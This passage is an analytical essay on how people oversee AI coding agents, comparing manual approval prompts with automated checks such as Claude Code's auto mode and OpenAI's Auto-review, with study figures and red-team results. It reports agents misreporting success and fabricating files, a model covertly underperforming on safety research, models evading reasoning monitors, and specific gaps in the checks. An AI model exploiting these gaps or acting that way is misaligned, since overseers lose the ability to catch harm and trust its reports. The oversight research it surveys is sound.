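Part of the argument is that careless approvals can affect training in ways that weaken later oversight. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and according to Mitchell and colleagues they often judge deployed agents by how many tasks get completed and how often users disapprove. A tired user might accept a plan because it reads smoothly, when an alert user would have questioned it. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries, fewer interruptions and plans that are easy to skim. Such output encourages users to check even less carefully before their next approvals.

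This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever what is measured (approval) differs from what is wanted (correct work that somebody has examined). AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on a measure without achieving the purpose behind it, and here the weak point in the measure is the person who gives approval.

Mitchell and colleagues present this as a potential loop and do not measure it, but they cite research that supports parts of it. In some of that research, chatbots agreed with users more often than people did, and users preferred and trusted the more agreeable chatbots. So in conversation, what people reward can differ from what serves them. In other work they cite, agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files. That shows agents can produce misleading reports, but not that they learned to do so from careless approvals. The link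 from a tired user's click on a permission prompt to a change in the next model has the least support.

An experiment could test that link. A developer would train two copies of the same agent, one on audited approvals from rested reviewers and the other on approvals collected late in long sessions. Fresh reviewers, not knowing which copy they had, would then examine work from both, with the same errors planted in each. If the hypothesis is right, they would approve more of the second copy's work and catch fewer of its errors, even though the work was no better. Outside the laboratory, evidence for the link would be approval rates that rise from version to version while independent audits find as many mistakes as before. The audits are necessary because approval rates could also rise if the agents' work improved.

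The loop also depends on how much developers still use human approval in training. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers are shifting toward feedback from AI models, and they treat this as a reason not to rely on human feedback to correct agents. The shift would also weaken their loop, because an agent can't learn from approval clicks that aren't in its training data.

### Three objections and how well the replies hold up

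Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will learn how far to trust agents as they did with search engines and autocomplete. They argue that a search engine returns a result for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they unfold. They add that reports of lost concentration are already accumulating, and that agents change faster than people can adjust. The reports are weak evidence about the long run. The pace of change is the strongest argument, because experience with one model's mistakes may be a poor guide to the next model's.

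People may already be adapting by checking less. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues examined an AI system's work at first and then decided, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." This is a reasonable response to repeated success, but it leaves the rare errors uncaught. Long experience hasn't solved the problem elsewhere either. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited Bainbridge's paper with case studies from three domains and concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable "but the ironies are still there".

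The objection that better tools will solve the problem is harder to answer, and Mitchell and colleagues concede part of it. They reply that an explanation needs a reader with the attention and knowledge to judge it, that explanations can themselves be wrong or too persuasive, and that no interface prevents the fatigue of a long session. This is plausible, but design can make a large difference. Chrome's users clicked through certificate warnings 37 percentage points more often than Firefox's. Akhawe and Felt calculated that up to 15 of those points might reflect Chrome blocking some important sites outright. Much of the remaining gap probably came from how the two warnings worked. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, people understood their code better when the agent wrote simpler code. More automation makes failures worse, according to training slides from NASA, which propose reducing the damage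 through transparency that supports situation awareness.

Bainbridge pointed out that when an alarm is used to monitor a system, somebody still has to notice if the alarm stops working, and operators won't check a system that has run well for a long time. Many of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose are also design changes, such as planting known errors to see whether reviewers find them. It is still disputed whether tools are enough without changes to staffing, working hours and practice.

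The third objection is that better-aligned models, which more reliably do what people want, will need less oversight. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated an agent that needs no oversight, that some failures are unavoidable because users want conflicting things, and that training on the preferences of inattentive people could make matters worse. These points rebut the claim that oversight will soon be obsolete, but not the more modest claim that a safer agent can make up for a weaker overseer.

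Suppose an older agent takes 100 harmful actions a year and its reviewers catch 50. A newer agent takes 10, and its reviewers, who have grown careless, catch one. The detection rate has fallen from 50% to 10%, yet the number of harmful actions that get through has also fallen, from 50 to nine. Oversight has weakened, as Mitchell and colleagues say it will, but the firm is better off if the remaining failures are no worse than the old ones. The nine could easily do more harm than the 50 if one of them wipes the payments database and nobody on the staff still knows how to rebuild it. For this reason, Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, might require the greatest investment in training their operators.

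## The case that oversight moves from approving actions to monitoring them

Users who stop reading permission prompts may still be overseeing the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that experienced users stop approving each action because they have found a better way to supervise, which is to let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters". Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since customers who are comfortable leaving an agent to work will probably use it more.

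### Why monitoring might work better than approval

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to move an online shop's checkout page to a new payment library. If she approves every action, she might answer 40 prompts, most of them to read a file or run the tests. Because each prompt shows her only one command, she could approve all 40 without realising that the agent has misunderstood the task. If she lets the agent run without approving each action and watches which files it changes, she may notice when it starts editing the refunds code, which has nothing to do with her request, and stop it.

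A user who barely reads approval prompts loses little by giving them up. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, most approved a plainly dangerous command.

She also doesn't have to be quick, because people can undo most of what a coding agent does. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions in a large sample were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Harmful actions could be irreversible more often, but *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, also found few that were. It examined 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something a coding agent had done. The agent had damaged the code or another system in 1,372 of them, and the damage was hard to reverse in only 11. A language model made these judgements, and it matched human ratings of severity only 64% of the time, so the exact count is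 uncertain. The study also leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed.

Users who let an agent run still make many of the important decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Deciding that refunds are out of scope gives an engineer more control than approving a command that opens a file.

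### What Anthropic measured

The February study covers whole Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, along with a random sample of 998,481 individual tool calls by agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models. Claude classified the data, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking its classifications against the underlying transcripts.

The main finding is that users both auto-approve more and interrupt more as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, a turn being the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping, while more experienced users interrupted in about 9%. The rise in interruptions suggests that experienced users still monitor the agent, since users who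 had stopped caring would probably interrupt less.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the longest turns grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, so Anthropic suspects that growing trust was part of the cause. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

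Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

The sample of tool calls covers more uses in less detail. A human was involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and Anthropic adds that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. Across all tasks, 73% of calls appeared to have a human in the loop. This is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes misclassified calls as having human involvement, for example when an agent was moderating a message that a person had written.

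### Permission prompts are disappearing

Anthropic published newer figures in August 2026, when it made an automated check the default in Claude Code. Anthropic chose which figures to release, and they support the change. Users approved 97% of permission prompts. As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a standing rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

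Most of these rules are very broad. About 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed the agent to run any program in a language such as Python. The second kind of rule allows almost as much as the first, because a Python program can delete files or send data over the internet. A user who creates such a rule to stop prompts about a harmless script has also approved scripts that the agent hasn't written yet.

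According to other 2026 figures, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts and that Anthropic has called unsafe in most situations. At some point, 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool, has moved in the same direction. Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* describes a mode in which an automated check reviews the riskier actions. The check blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and the agent can often find another route without involving the user. Only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user at all. Gomes and McPeak work on the product, and they don't report how often users step in on their own.

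These figures show that people approve fewer actions individually, but they don't show whether someone who clicked "don't ask again" is monitoring the agent months later.

The new default also makes the February study harder to apply to new users. Users in the study began by approving each action and relaxed the settings as they gained experience. Since August 14, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started with the automated check, unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. If people learn when to intervene by first seeing each action, new users may never acquire the skill that Anthropic attributes to experienced ones.

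### Whether more interruptions mean more monitoring

Auto-approval and interruptions both rise with users' experience, and Anthropic infers from this that experienced users actively monitor the agent. But the published figures are averages for users at each level of experience, so they don't show whether the interruptions happen in the auto-approved sessions.

Greater use of auto-approval is probably not the only reason experienced users interrupt more often. If people's habits within each mode never changed, and experienced users simply auto-approved 40% of sessions instead of 20%, the average interruption rate would rise from 5% to 9% only if people interrupted 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and 1% in the others (assuming both kinds have equally many turns). A gap that wide is hard to believe. Experienced users may also have become more watchful, or they may have attempted harder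 tasks, which Anthropic acknowledges would require more human input.

The rate at which people intervene can't by itself show whether oversight is working, because a rise and a fall can both be good signs. Interruptions by Anthropic's experienced customers went up, which the company takes as a sign of active monitoring. Interventions by its own staff went down, which it takes as a sign that the agent needed less help. Both interpretations could be right, and the two measures differ, since one counts per turn and the other per session. Judging whether oversight works would require knowing how many harmful actions the agent took and how many of them people stopped.

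Users' reasons for interrupting are a more direct test. Anthropic had Claude group 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user had enough help to carry on alone, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% their requirements had changed. No listed reason is that the agent was about to do something dangerous, though some corrections may well have prevented harm, and the list doesn't cover about a third of interruptions. Still, people mostly seem to interrupt because the work is going badly, and they can notice that an agent is slow without understanding what it is doing.

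Ordinary corrections sometimes stop an agent from overstepping. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for a change to a README file, the introductory document of a software project. The agent began running installation commands instead, and the user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. The user was probably just annoyed, but those commands could have changed their computer.

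*SWE-chat* is also the best independent check on Anthropic's figures. Baumann and colleagues, at Stanford, collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, most of them using Claude Code. Claude Code users, including those who left practically all the coding to the agent, interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. The rate stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026. These developers are early adopters working in public, and about 16% of the sessions come from the project of the company that makes the logging tool. Developers who abandoned a failed session may also have left no record of it.

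These users objected to the agent's work about ten times as often after it had finished a turn as they did by interrupting one. After roughly 46% of prompts, the user's next message rejected the work, corrected it or reported that it had failed. A language model identified these responses and agreed with human labels about four times in five, so the percentage is approximate.

In 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted, the agent's last step had been to leave planning mode and start carrying out a plan, although that step makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls. These users stopped the agent after seeing what it intended to do and before it changed any code, which is closer to reviewing a plan than to monitoring a run.

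Interviews give the same impression. The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely monitored agents in real time, and most never actively looked at the agent's reasoning as it worked. A few became suspicious when a run took unusually long. The researchers think one reason is that the developers gave agents small tasks, which finished quickly and produced output that was easy to review. One developer preferred to restart the agent with a better prompt, because an agent that had gone off course rarely recovered. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, before the period Anthropic studied, and habits may have changed since.

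Many experienced users don't want to watch an agent continuously. Of the 21 surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred the agent to check in at important milestones, and another two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. Thirteen of the 21 worried about subtle bugs that get through review.

The evidence supports a shift away from approving individual actions, but "monitoring" is a misleading name for what replaces it. Most users seem to look at the plan, leave the agent alone for a minute or so, and then react to the result. This may be adequate oversight for short coding tasks. It seems much less adequate for an hour-long task, because the agent can do a lot before the user looks again.

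### How much a person could watch

Agents produce output faster than users can read it. In the sessions Anthropic studied, each prompt led to about 10 actions and 2,400 words of output on average. Reading 2,400 words takes ten minutes at 240 words a minute, but the median turn in the February study lasted 45 seconds. Expert users are supposed to be best at monitoring, but they have the most to read. Their sessions produced about 3,200 words per prompt, compared with 600 for novices.

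Telemetry from Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* suggests that people are least involved in the longest turns. Jellyfish, which sells software for analysing engineering teams, calls supervision low when a person is active for no more than 30% of a turn. By that measure, supervision was low in 9% of ordinary turns and 83% of the longest 0.1%. Part of the difference arises because two minutes of typing is a much smaller share of a 90-minute turn than of a three-minute one. Jellyfish also can't detect someone who watches without typing, or tell whether a message was meant to stop the agent or to give it more information.

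Running several agents at once divides a person's attention further. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed usage of OpenAI's Codex, and all six authors list OpenAI as an affiliation. *Agentic AI turns work into delegation*, Buteau's summary of the paper, reports that about two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran two sessions at the same time. Among OpenAI's own staff, however, 28.6% ran five or more agents at once during the week studied. Someone with five agents can check on each in turn, but the other four are unattended while they do.

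The tasks are also getting larger. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, by May 2026 a quarter of sampled individual users had given Codex at least one task that OpenAI estimated would take a person more than eight hours. The agent may finish much sooner, but the user still has a day's worth of work to check.

### When the agent stops to ask

Users don't have to watch an agent constantly if it reliably stops when it needs their input. Anthropic describes such stops as another form of oversight and trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous. In a sample of 500,000 interactive sessions, Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It also asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests that Claude has some ability to recognise uncertainty.

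Claude's stops, like the interruptions, mostly concerned the task. Claude stopped to offer a choice between approaches 35% of the time, to gather test results or other diagnostic information 21%, to clarify a vague request 13% and to ask for missing credentials or access 12%. Only 11% of the stops were requests for approval before taking an action.

Baumann and colleagues found far fewer stops, with Claude Code asking for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. The two studies may have measured different things. Anthropic included pauses for test results and missing passwords, while Baumann and colleagues seem to have relied on the agent's tool for asking users questions, which would miss questions asked in ordinary text. Whether agents stop themselves more often than people stop them will remain unsettled until someone applies one definition to both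 sets of sessions.

A more basic limit is that an agent asks only when it detects a reason to. In one of the earlier examples of overeager behaviour, the agent that tried to delete a similarly named job could have asked whose it was, but it acted on a guess. Tang and colleagues found many milder cases. In about 27% of their episodes, the agent had misread what the developer wanted, often because the request left out something important and the agent made a plausible guess. One developer asked for pagination, meaning separate pages with buttons, and got a page that scrolled forever. A single question would have prevented this. An agent also has no reason to ask for help if it wrongly concludes that it has finished. In about 23% of episodes, some of which also involved misreadings, the agent misreported its own work, for example by announcing success when the feature still didn't work.

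The agents also rarely fixed such mistakes unprompted. Among the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, the agent corrected itself in 3% and fixed the mistake only after the developer objected in 91%. The study's design exaggerates this contrast because it counts a failure only if the developer complained about it, so a mistake that the agent fixed first would normally not appear in the data.

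### Runs with nobody there to interrupt

All of Anthropic's figures on auto-approval and interruptions come from interactive sessions, in which a user has typed a request and is probably still nearby. They provide very little evidence about agents that start when no user is present. Anthropic's later report on 400,000 sessions also excludes non-interactive use, which the company calls "a substantial share of activity".

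The sample of tool calls gives a rough lower bound on unattended work. If at most 73% of calls had a human in the loop, at least 27% had none that Anthropic could see. This part of the estimate is fairly reliable because Claude was nearly always right when it judged that nobody was involved. Somebody may still have reviewed the results later in a system that Anthropic can't observe. The share is also measured in individual actions, so agents that take many small steps count for more than those that take a few.

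Much of this work looks harmless. One group of calls runs routine health checks on computer systems, triggered by the kind of heartbeat described earlier. On scales from 1 to 10, Claude rated these calls 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Agents that watch an inbox and alert staff to urgent messages scored 7.5 and 1.7. Autonomous cryptocurrency trading scored only 2.2 for risk, though Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

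Anthropic acknowledges that software is also unusually easy to supervise, because people can test code and compare versions before releasing it. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it. Tang and colleagues doubt that even software developers will keep up with continuous review as more agents work in the background.

User interruptions and agent questions lose most of their value when no one is in the session. For example, Dana's agent sorts support requests every night. If it starts marking urgent requests as spam at 2 a.m., she can't interrupt it, and if it has a question for her, it must wait until morning or guess. She can intervene only if something alerts her and she can still correct the labels when she sees the alert. Her agent takes 1,800 actions a month. At the average rate in Anthropic's sample, about 14 of them would be irreversible,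 and Dana would learn of those only afterward unless a run stopped to ask.

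## The case for replacing most human approvals with automated checks

Automated checks are practical because they can review the work of Dana's agent at 2 a.m., when she can't. Companies that sell agents go further and claim that these checks catch more dangerous actions than people do, even when the people are at their desks and answering every prompt.

Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic and concerns auto mode in Claude Code. Auto mode is also a selling point for Anthropic, which reports that customers on its business plans who use it submit about 25% more pull requests.

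### How auto mode judges an action

Suppose an engineer asks Claude Code to tidy up a project, and the agent proposes a command that deletes a folder. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the software puts each action through a fixed series of steps and stops at the first one that produces a decision.

1. It looks for a rule that the engineer or her employer has written. A rule can allow the action, forbid it or require a permission prompt. Auto mode ignores allow rules that are broad enough to let almost any program run, such as the standing permissions for Python described earlier.
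2. It allows actions that only read information, and most edits to files in the project folder.
3. It sends nearly everything else, including the command to delete the folder, to the classifier, a separate AI model.

The classifier reads the engineer's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's commands. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one might lead to a bad decision. It also doesn't normally see the files and web pages the agent has read, because an attacker might have planted instructions in them. A separate program scans that material and warns the agent about anything suspicious. Anthropic acknowledges that limiting what the classifier reads has a drawback. If the agent proposes to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the name or invented it.

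The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, told to err on the side of blocking, gives a yes or no, and a slower stage then reasons about whatever the filter flagged. In Anthropic's tests at launch, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from its own staff. The second stage cut this to 0.4%. But it also reversed some correct blocks, so the share of overeager actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%, which Anthropic accepted in return for far fewer needless blocks.

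The 17% figure comes from only 52 actions, about nine of which got through, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. For example, one user said "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force push, which overwrites the shared history of the code.

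### What it refuses and when it asks

By default, auto mode blocks data exfiltration, such as sending private code or passwords to an outside service, even if the user asks for it. An engineer who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

The classifier also blocks many actions, such as releasing changes to live systems, mass deletion of cloud storage and switching off automatic tests, unless the user has specifically asked for them. To authorise a force push, for example, the user has to say something like "force-push this branch" rather than "clean up the repo". One rule directly protects human oversight by stopping the agent from merging a pull request that no person has approved.

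Anthropic lets users and administrators rewrite the classifier's rules, so even the ban on exfiltration depends on the settings. Anyone who replaces the list of absolute bans without keeping the default entries removes it. A company that wants to be certain an action never runs can write a separate deny rule, which applies before the classifier checks the action.

Auto mode goes back to asking a person for permission after it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. It resumes once the user approves the waiting action. When Anthropic introduced the feature, it described this limit as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want, and the software ended the run if nobody could answer.

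It no longer does so. Anthropic now says that when a run started by a script has no way to ask anyone for approval, the agent skips the blocked action and keeps working. A scheduled task on Anthropic's cloud waits for an answer instead. The change could matter because an agent that keeps working can try again. Suppose the classifier misses 11% of dangerous attempts and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one gets through is about 30% for an agent that stops after three attempts and 90% for one that makes twenty. These figures are probably too high because real attempts resemble one another, but more attempts still increase the risk.

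Users originally had to turn auto mode on. Anthropic made it the default in Claude Code in August 2026, and announced on October 22 that most of its other Claude apps would follow the next week on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In current versions of Claude Code, auto mode is the default on every plan for sessions that a user starts in a terminal or the VS Code editor, except in organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law.

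### OpenAI's version

OpenAI released a similar check, called Auto-review, for Codex in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent acts freely inside a sandbox but has to ask before doing anything that crosses the boundary, such as contacting a website or editing files elsewhere. Auto-review sends that request to a second Codex agent instead of a person.

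The OpenAI researchers illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from the company's own use. Of these, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox without review. The reviewing agent approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses seven. Codex finds a safer route after four of the refusals, and stops to ask the user after the other three. It therefore stops to ask a person roughly 200 times less often than under manual approval.

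The reviewing agent has already refused all three actions that reach a person. If it wrongly approves a harmful action, nobody can object before it is carried out, so human coverage of these mistakes is zero until someone reviews the finished work.

OpenAI made a different choice about what the reviewer should see. The reviewer in *Auto-review* reads the agent's messages and the results of earlier commands, and it can look things up, so it could find out whose job the agent is about to cancel. But it is also exposed to text that an agent or an attacker has written to persuade it, and Trębacz and colleagues' testers found ways to mislead it. In OpenAI's tests on invented cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions.

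OpenAI's auto-review stops the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. It reviews only actions that Codex would otherwise have asked a person to approve. Scheduled Codex runs, which nobody is watching, normally use an approval policy of "never", and OpenAI says that in that case "there is nothing to review". The sandbox is then the only limit on those runs.

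### The experiment with 1,053 testers

The most direct comparison between people and an automated check is an experiment that Anthropic published with its August announcement. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. They worked in a test environment and answered Claude Code's permission prompts. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. The testers knew somebody was evaluating them, but not that the study was about how they answered the prompts.

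The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed six that testers refused. It follows that both caught 137 commands (143 minus 6) and neither caught 110.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
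| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode alone stopped 89.0% of the 1,053 commands. Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Adding a person to every prompt would have caught six more commands but interrupted everybody all day.

The testers did worst on the commands that auto mode missed, which are the ones a human reviewer would most need to catch. They refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed (six of 116). If their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. The commands that got past auto mode were apparently harder for people to recognise too. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, so one or two difficult ones might account for the whole pattern.

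The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This is the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe, measured on an agent's prompts instead of browser warnings. But fatigue seems to have been the smaller part of the problem, because the testers were already missing about five out of six dangerous commands early in the session.

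### Whether the testers were a fair comparison

The testers had nothing to lose by approving a command that would wipe an imaginary database. An engineer whose own database is at risk has a reason to read the prompt, so the experiment may understate how carefully people review commands at work. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. The 97% approval rate in real use doesn't show which effect is larger.

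The amount of information in the prompt probably matters more. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared several prompt designs. Participants approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests (55%) with a conventional prompt, 39 with a chronological log of the relevant facts, and 29 (24%) with the researchers' own design. The log accounted for most of the improvement, and the difference between the last two designs could be due to chance. Better information also slightly reduced approvals of safe requests, from 92% to 86%.

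Even with an ordinary prompt, people in that study caught 45% of unsafe requests, over three times the 13.6% caught in Anthropic's experiment. With better prompts, they caught 76%. The two studies used different tasks, and half of the requests in the study with the higher rates were unsafe, which would keep people more alert than real work, where a dangerous request might turn up once in hundreds. Still, the 13.6% figure comes from one kind of prompt under one set of conditions, so it isn't a fixed limit on human judgement.

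Anthropic's experiment also leaves out false alarms, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The low rate of wrong blocks at launch is somewhat reassuring, but it comes from a different sample and an earlier version.

The commands were also clearly dangerous. The hard cases for an agent's owner usually involve ordinary commands that may go further than she intended.

### Harm in real sessions

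For its second comparison, Anthropic examined real Claude Code sessions from May to June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a live database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

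These percentages are shares of *flagged* sessions. Working out the risk of an ordinary session also requires knowing how many sessions each mode had and how many of them the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the systems flagged 1,000 in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode. Serious harm would then appear in 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have slightly more sessions with serious harm despite its lower percentage. The true numbers might equally favour auto mode by more than the published percentages do.

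People also choose their mode to suit the task. Vorwerck (2026) describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who switches out of auto mode and checks each step by hand whenever he works on live infrastructure. The example comes from *Running auto mode in production*, Anthropic's own collection of customer stories. If others do the same, serious accidents will be more common in manual sessions because more of those sessions take place where serious accidents are possible. A fair comparison would assign the mode at random for similar tasks, which Anthropic could do with willing customers.

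### Tests by outsiders

Anthropic brought in other companies, including Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project it protects. Apollo retested the classifier, partly with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets of attacks, the share that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7%.

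The combined figure slightly overstates the improvement because it includes attacks that Anthropic had been able to study. On the unseen set, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If it had started from a 12% miss rate there too, it would have finished at just under 8%, so the improvement still carried over to new attacks. Anthropic cautions that the 7% isn't an estimate for ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

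A second firm, Trajectory Labs, tried to hijack agents through instructions hidden in material the agents would read. None of its 720 attempts against Anthropic's newest models succeeded with auto mode on. But the average success rate against those models was only 0.09% even with permission checks turned off, so auto mode had very few successful attacks left to prevent.

Anthropic commissioned both tests. Simon Willison, a developer who has long warned about hijacked agents, accepted in August that people are bad at reviewing endless approval prompts, but asked for more independent confirmation. He doubted that any version of auto mode could stop an agent from running an innocent-looking package that steals data.

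Independent researchers had already found weaknesses in an earlier version of auto mode. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as to cancel "my stale job" when there were several similar jobs, some of them other people's. The agent attempted 142 actions that went beyond the request, and auto mode let 115 of them (81%) through.

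That figure has two causes. Fifty-one of the unsafe actions were edits to files inside the project folder, which the classifier doesn't check. For instance, when the usual tool for deleting stored files was missing, the agent edited the file that listed them. Anthropic exempts such edits because programmers can review and reverse them later, which works for source code but less well for a file that controls a running system. The classifier checked the other 91 unsafe actions and allowed 64 of them. It also blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions it checked.

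Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They also had no human reviewers, so we don't know whether a person would have done better. But their results are consistent with Anthropic's account of its misses, in which the classifier detects the danger but misjudges whether the action was permitted. An agent's owner is best placed to catch that kind of mistake, because she knows what she meant.

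### Blind spots that the check and the agent share

A second reviewer adds little if it overlooks the same things as the first. An AI check can miss the same problems as the agent because both lack the same information or reason the same way.

Lack of information is the better documented problem. For example, an agent might propose to run "make clean", a common command for deleting temporary files. A settings file in the project determines what the command deletes, which could include the source code, and the command looks the same either way. For *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command starts a destructive tool. Harm followed in 71.6% of the tasks with no check and in 62.7% with auto mode. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the figures were 19.7% and 14.8%. The runs without a check used different agent software, so the check may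 not explain the whole difference.

They then replaced auto mode's classifier with a check that runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, looks at what changed, and undoes the command if the change goes beyond the request. With the same agent and the same reviewing model, the share of the 102 tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. The reviewing model could recognise the damage once it was shown what a command had changed. Such a check can undo only changes to the isolated copy. It can't take back an email, for example, so it has to keep commands off the network while it tests them.

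Auto mode's classifier ran on an OpenAI model in this test, so the figures don't describe the product that Anthropic sells. The agent was a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash. Using models from two different companies did not remove the blind spot, because neither model could see inside the tool.

There is less evidence about shared reasoning. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), which tested Claude models on faulty code, warns that language models can favour output that resembles their own. In Claude Code, the agent and the classifier are normally both Claude models, and if the usual classifier is unavailable, the session's own model may take over the reviewing. Two models from one company could easily make the same mistake about which commands are safe. Hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier prevents them from swaying its decision, but doesn't correct a mistake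 that both models make. Measuring the effect would require giving the same agent's actions, with the same information, to reviewers from its own model family and from other families, and comparing what each one missed.

### When the model is the problem

These checks mainly guard against agents that go too far while trying to help, or that an attacker has hijacked. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review doesn't protect against scheming, in which a model strategically hides what it is trying to do. Such a model could word its requests to look harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions.

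Monitoring of that kind seems to be getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the newest models are harder to oversee than earlier ones. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that this class of model could evade monitors that read its reasoning, based mostly on tests in which the model was instructed to try. OpenAI also found that the model was less likely overall than its predecessor to break safety restrictions.

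Auto mode doesn't read the agent's reasoning, so it works just as well if that reasoning becomes less revealing. But some harms involve no forbidden action. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that its monitors mostly missed this. A check for deletions and data leaks won't catch an agent doing a job badly, so somebody has to look at the work.

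### Who oversees the check

For most users, the company that sells the agent decides what the check permits. Anthropic writes the default rules, chooses the model that applies them and changes both between versions. The check increasingly runs on its servers instead of the customer's machine. Users can add their own rules, but few are likely to read the defaults first.

OpenAI publishes the policy that its reviewing agent follows, so anyone can read it and object. Anthropic also lets users print auto mode's rules, but *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for agents, notes that the source code isn't public, so the study could test auto mode only from inside Claude Code. When the study put proposed actions into the user's own message, auto mode allowed all of them, which is roughly what its rules on consent imply. Auto mode does much less to protect users from their own mistaken requests than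 from an agent that does more than they want.

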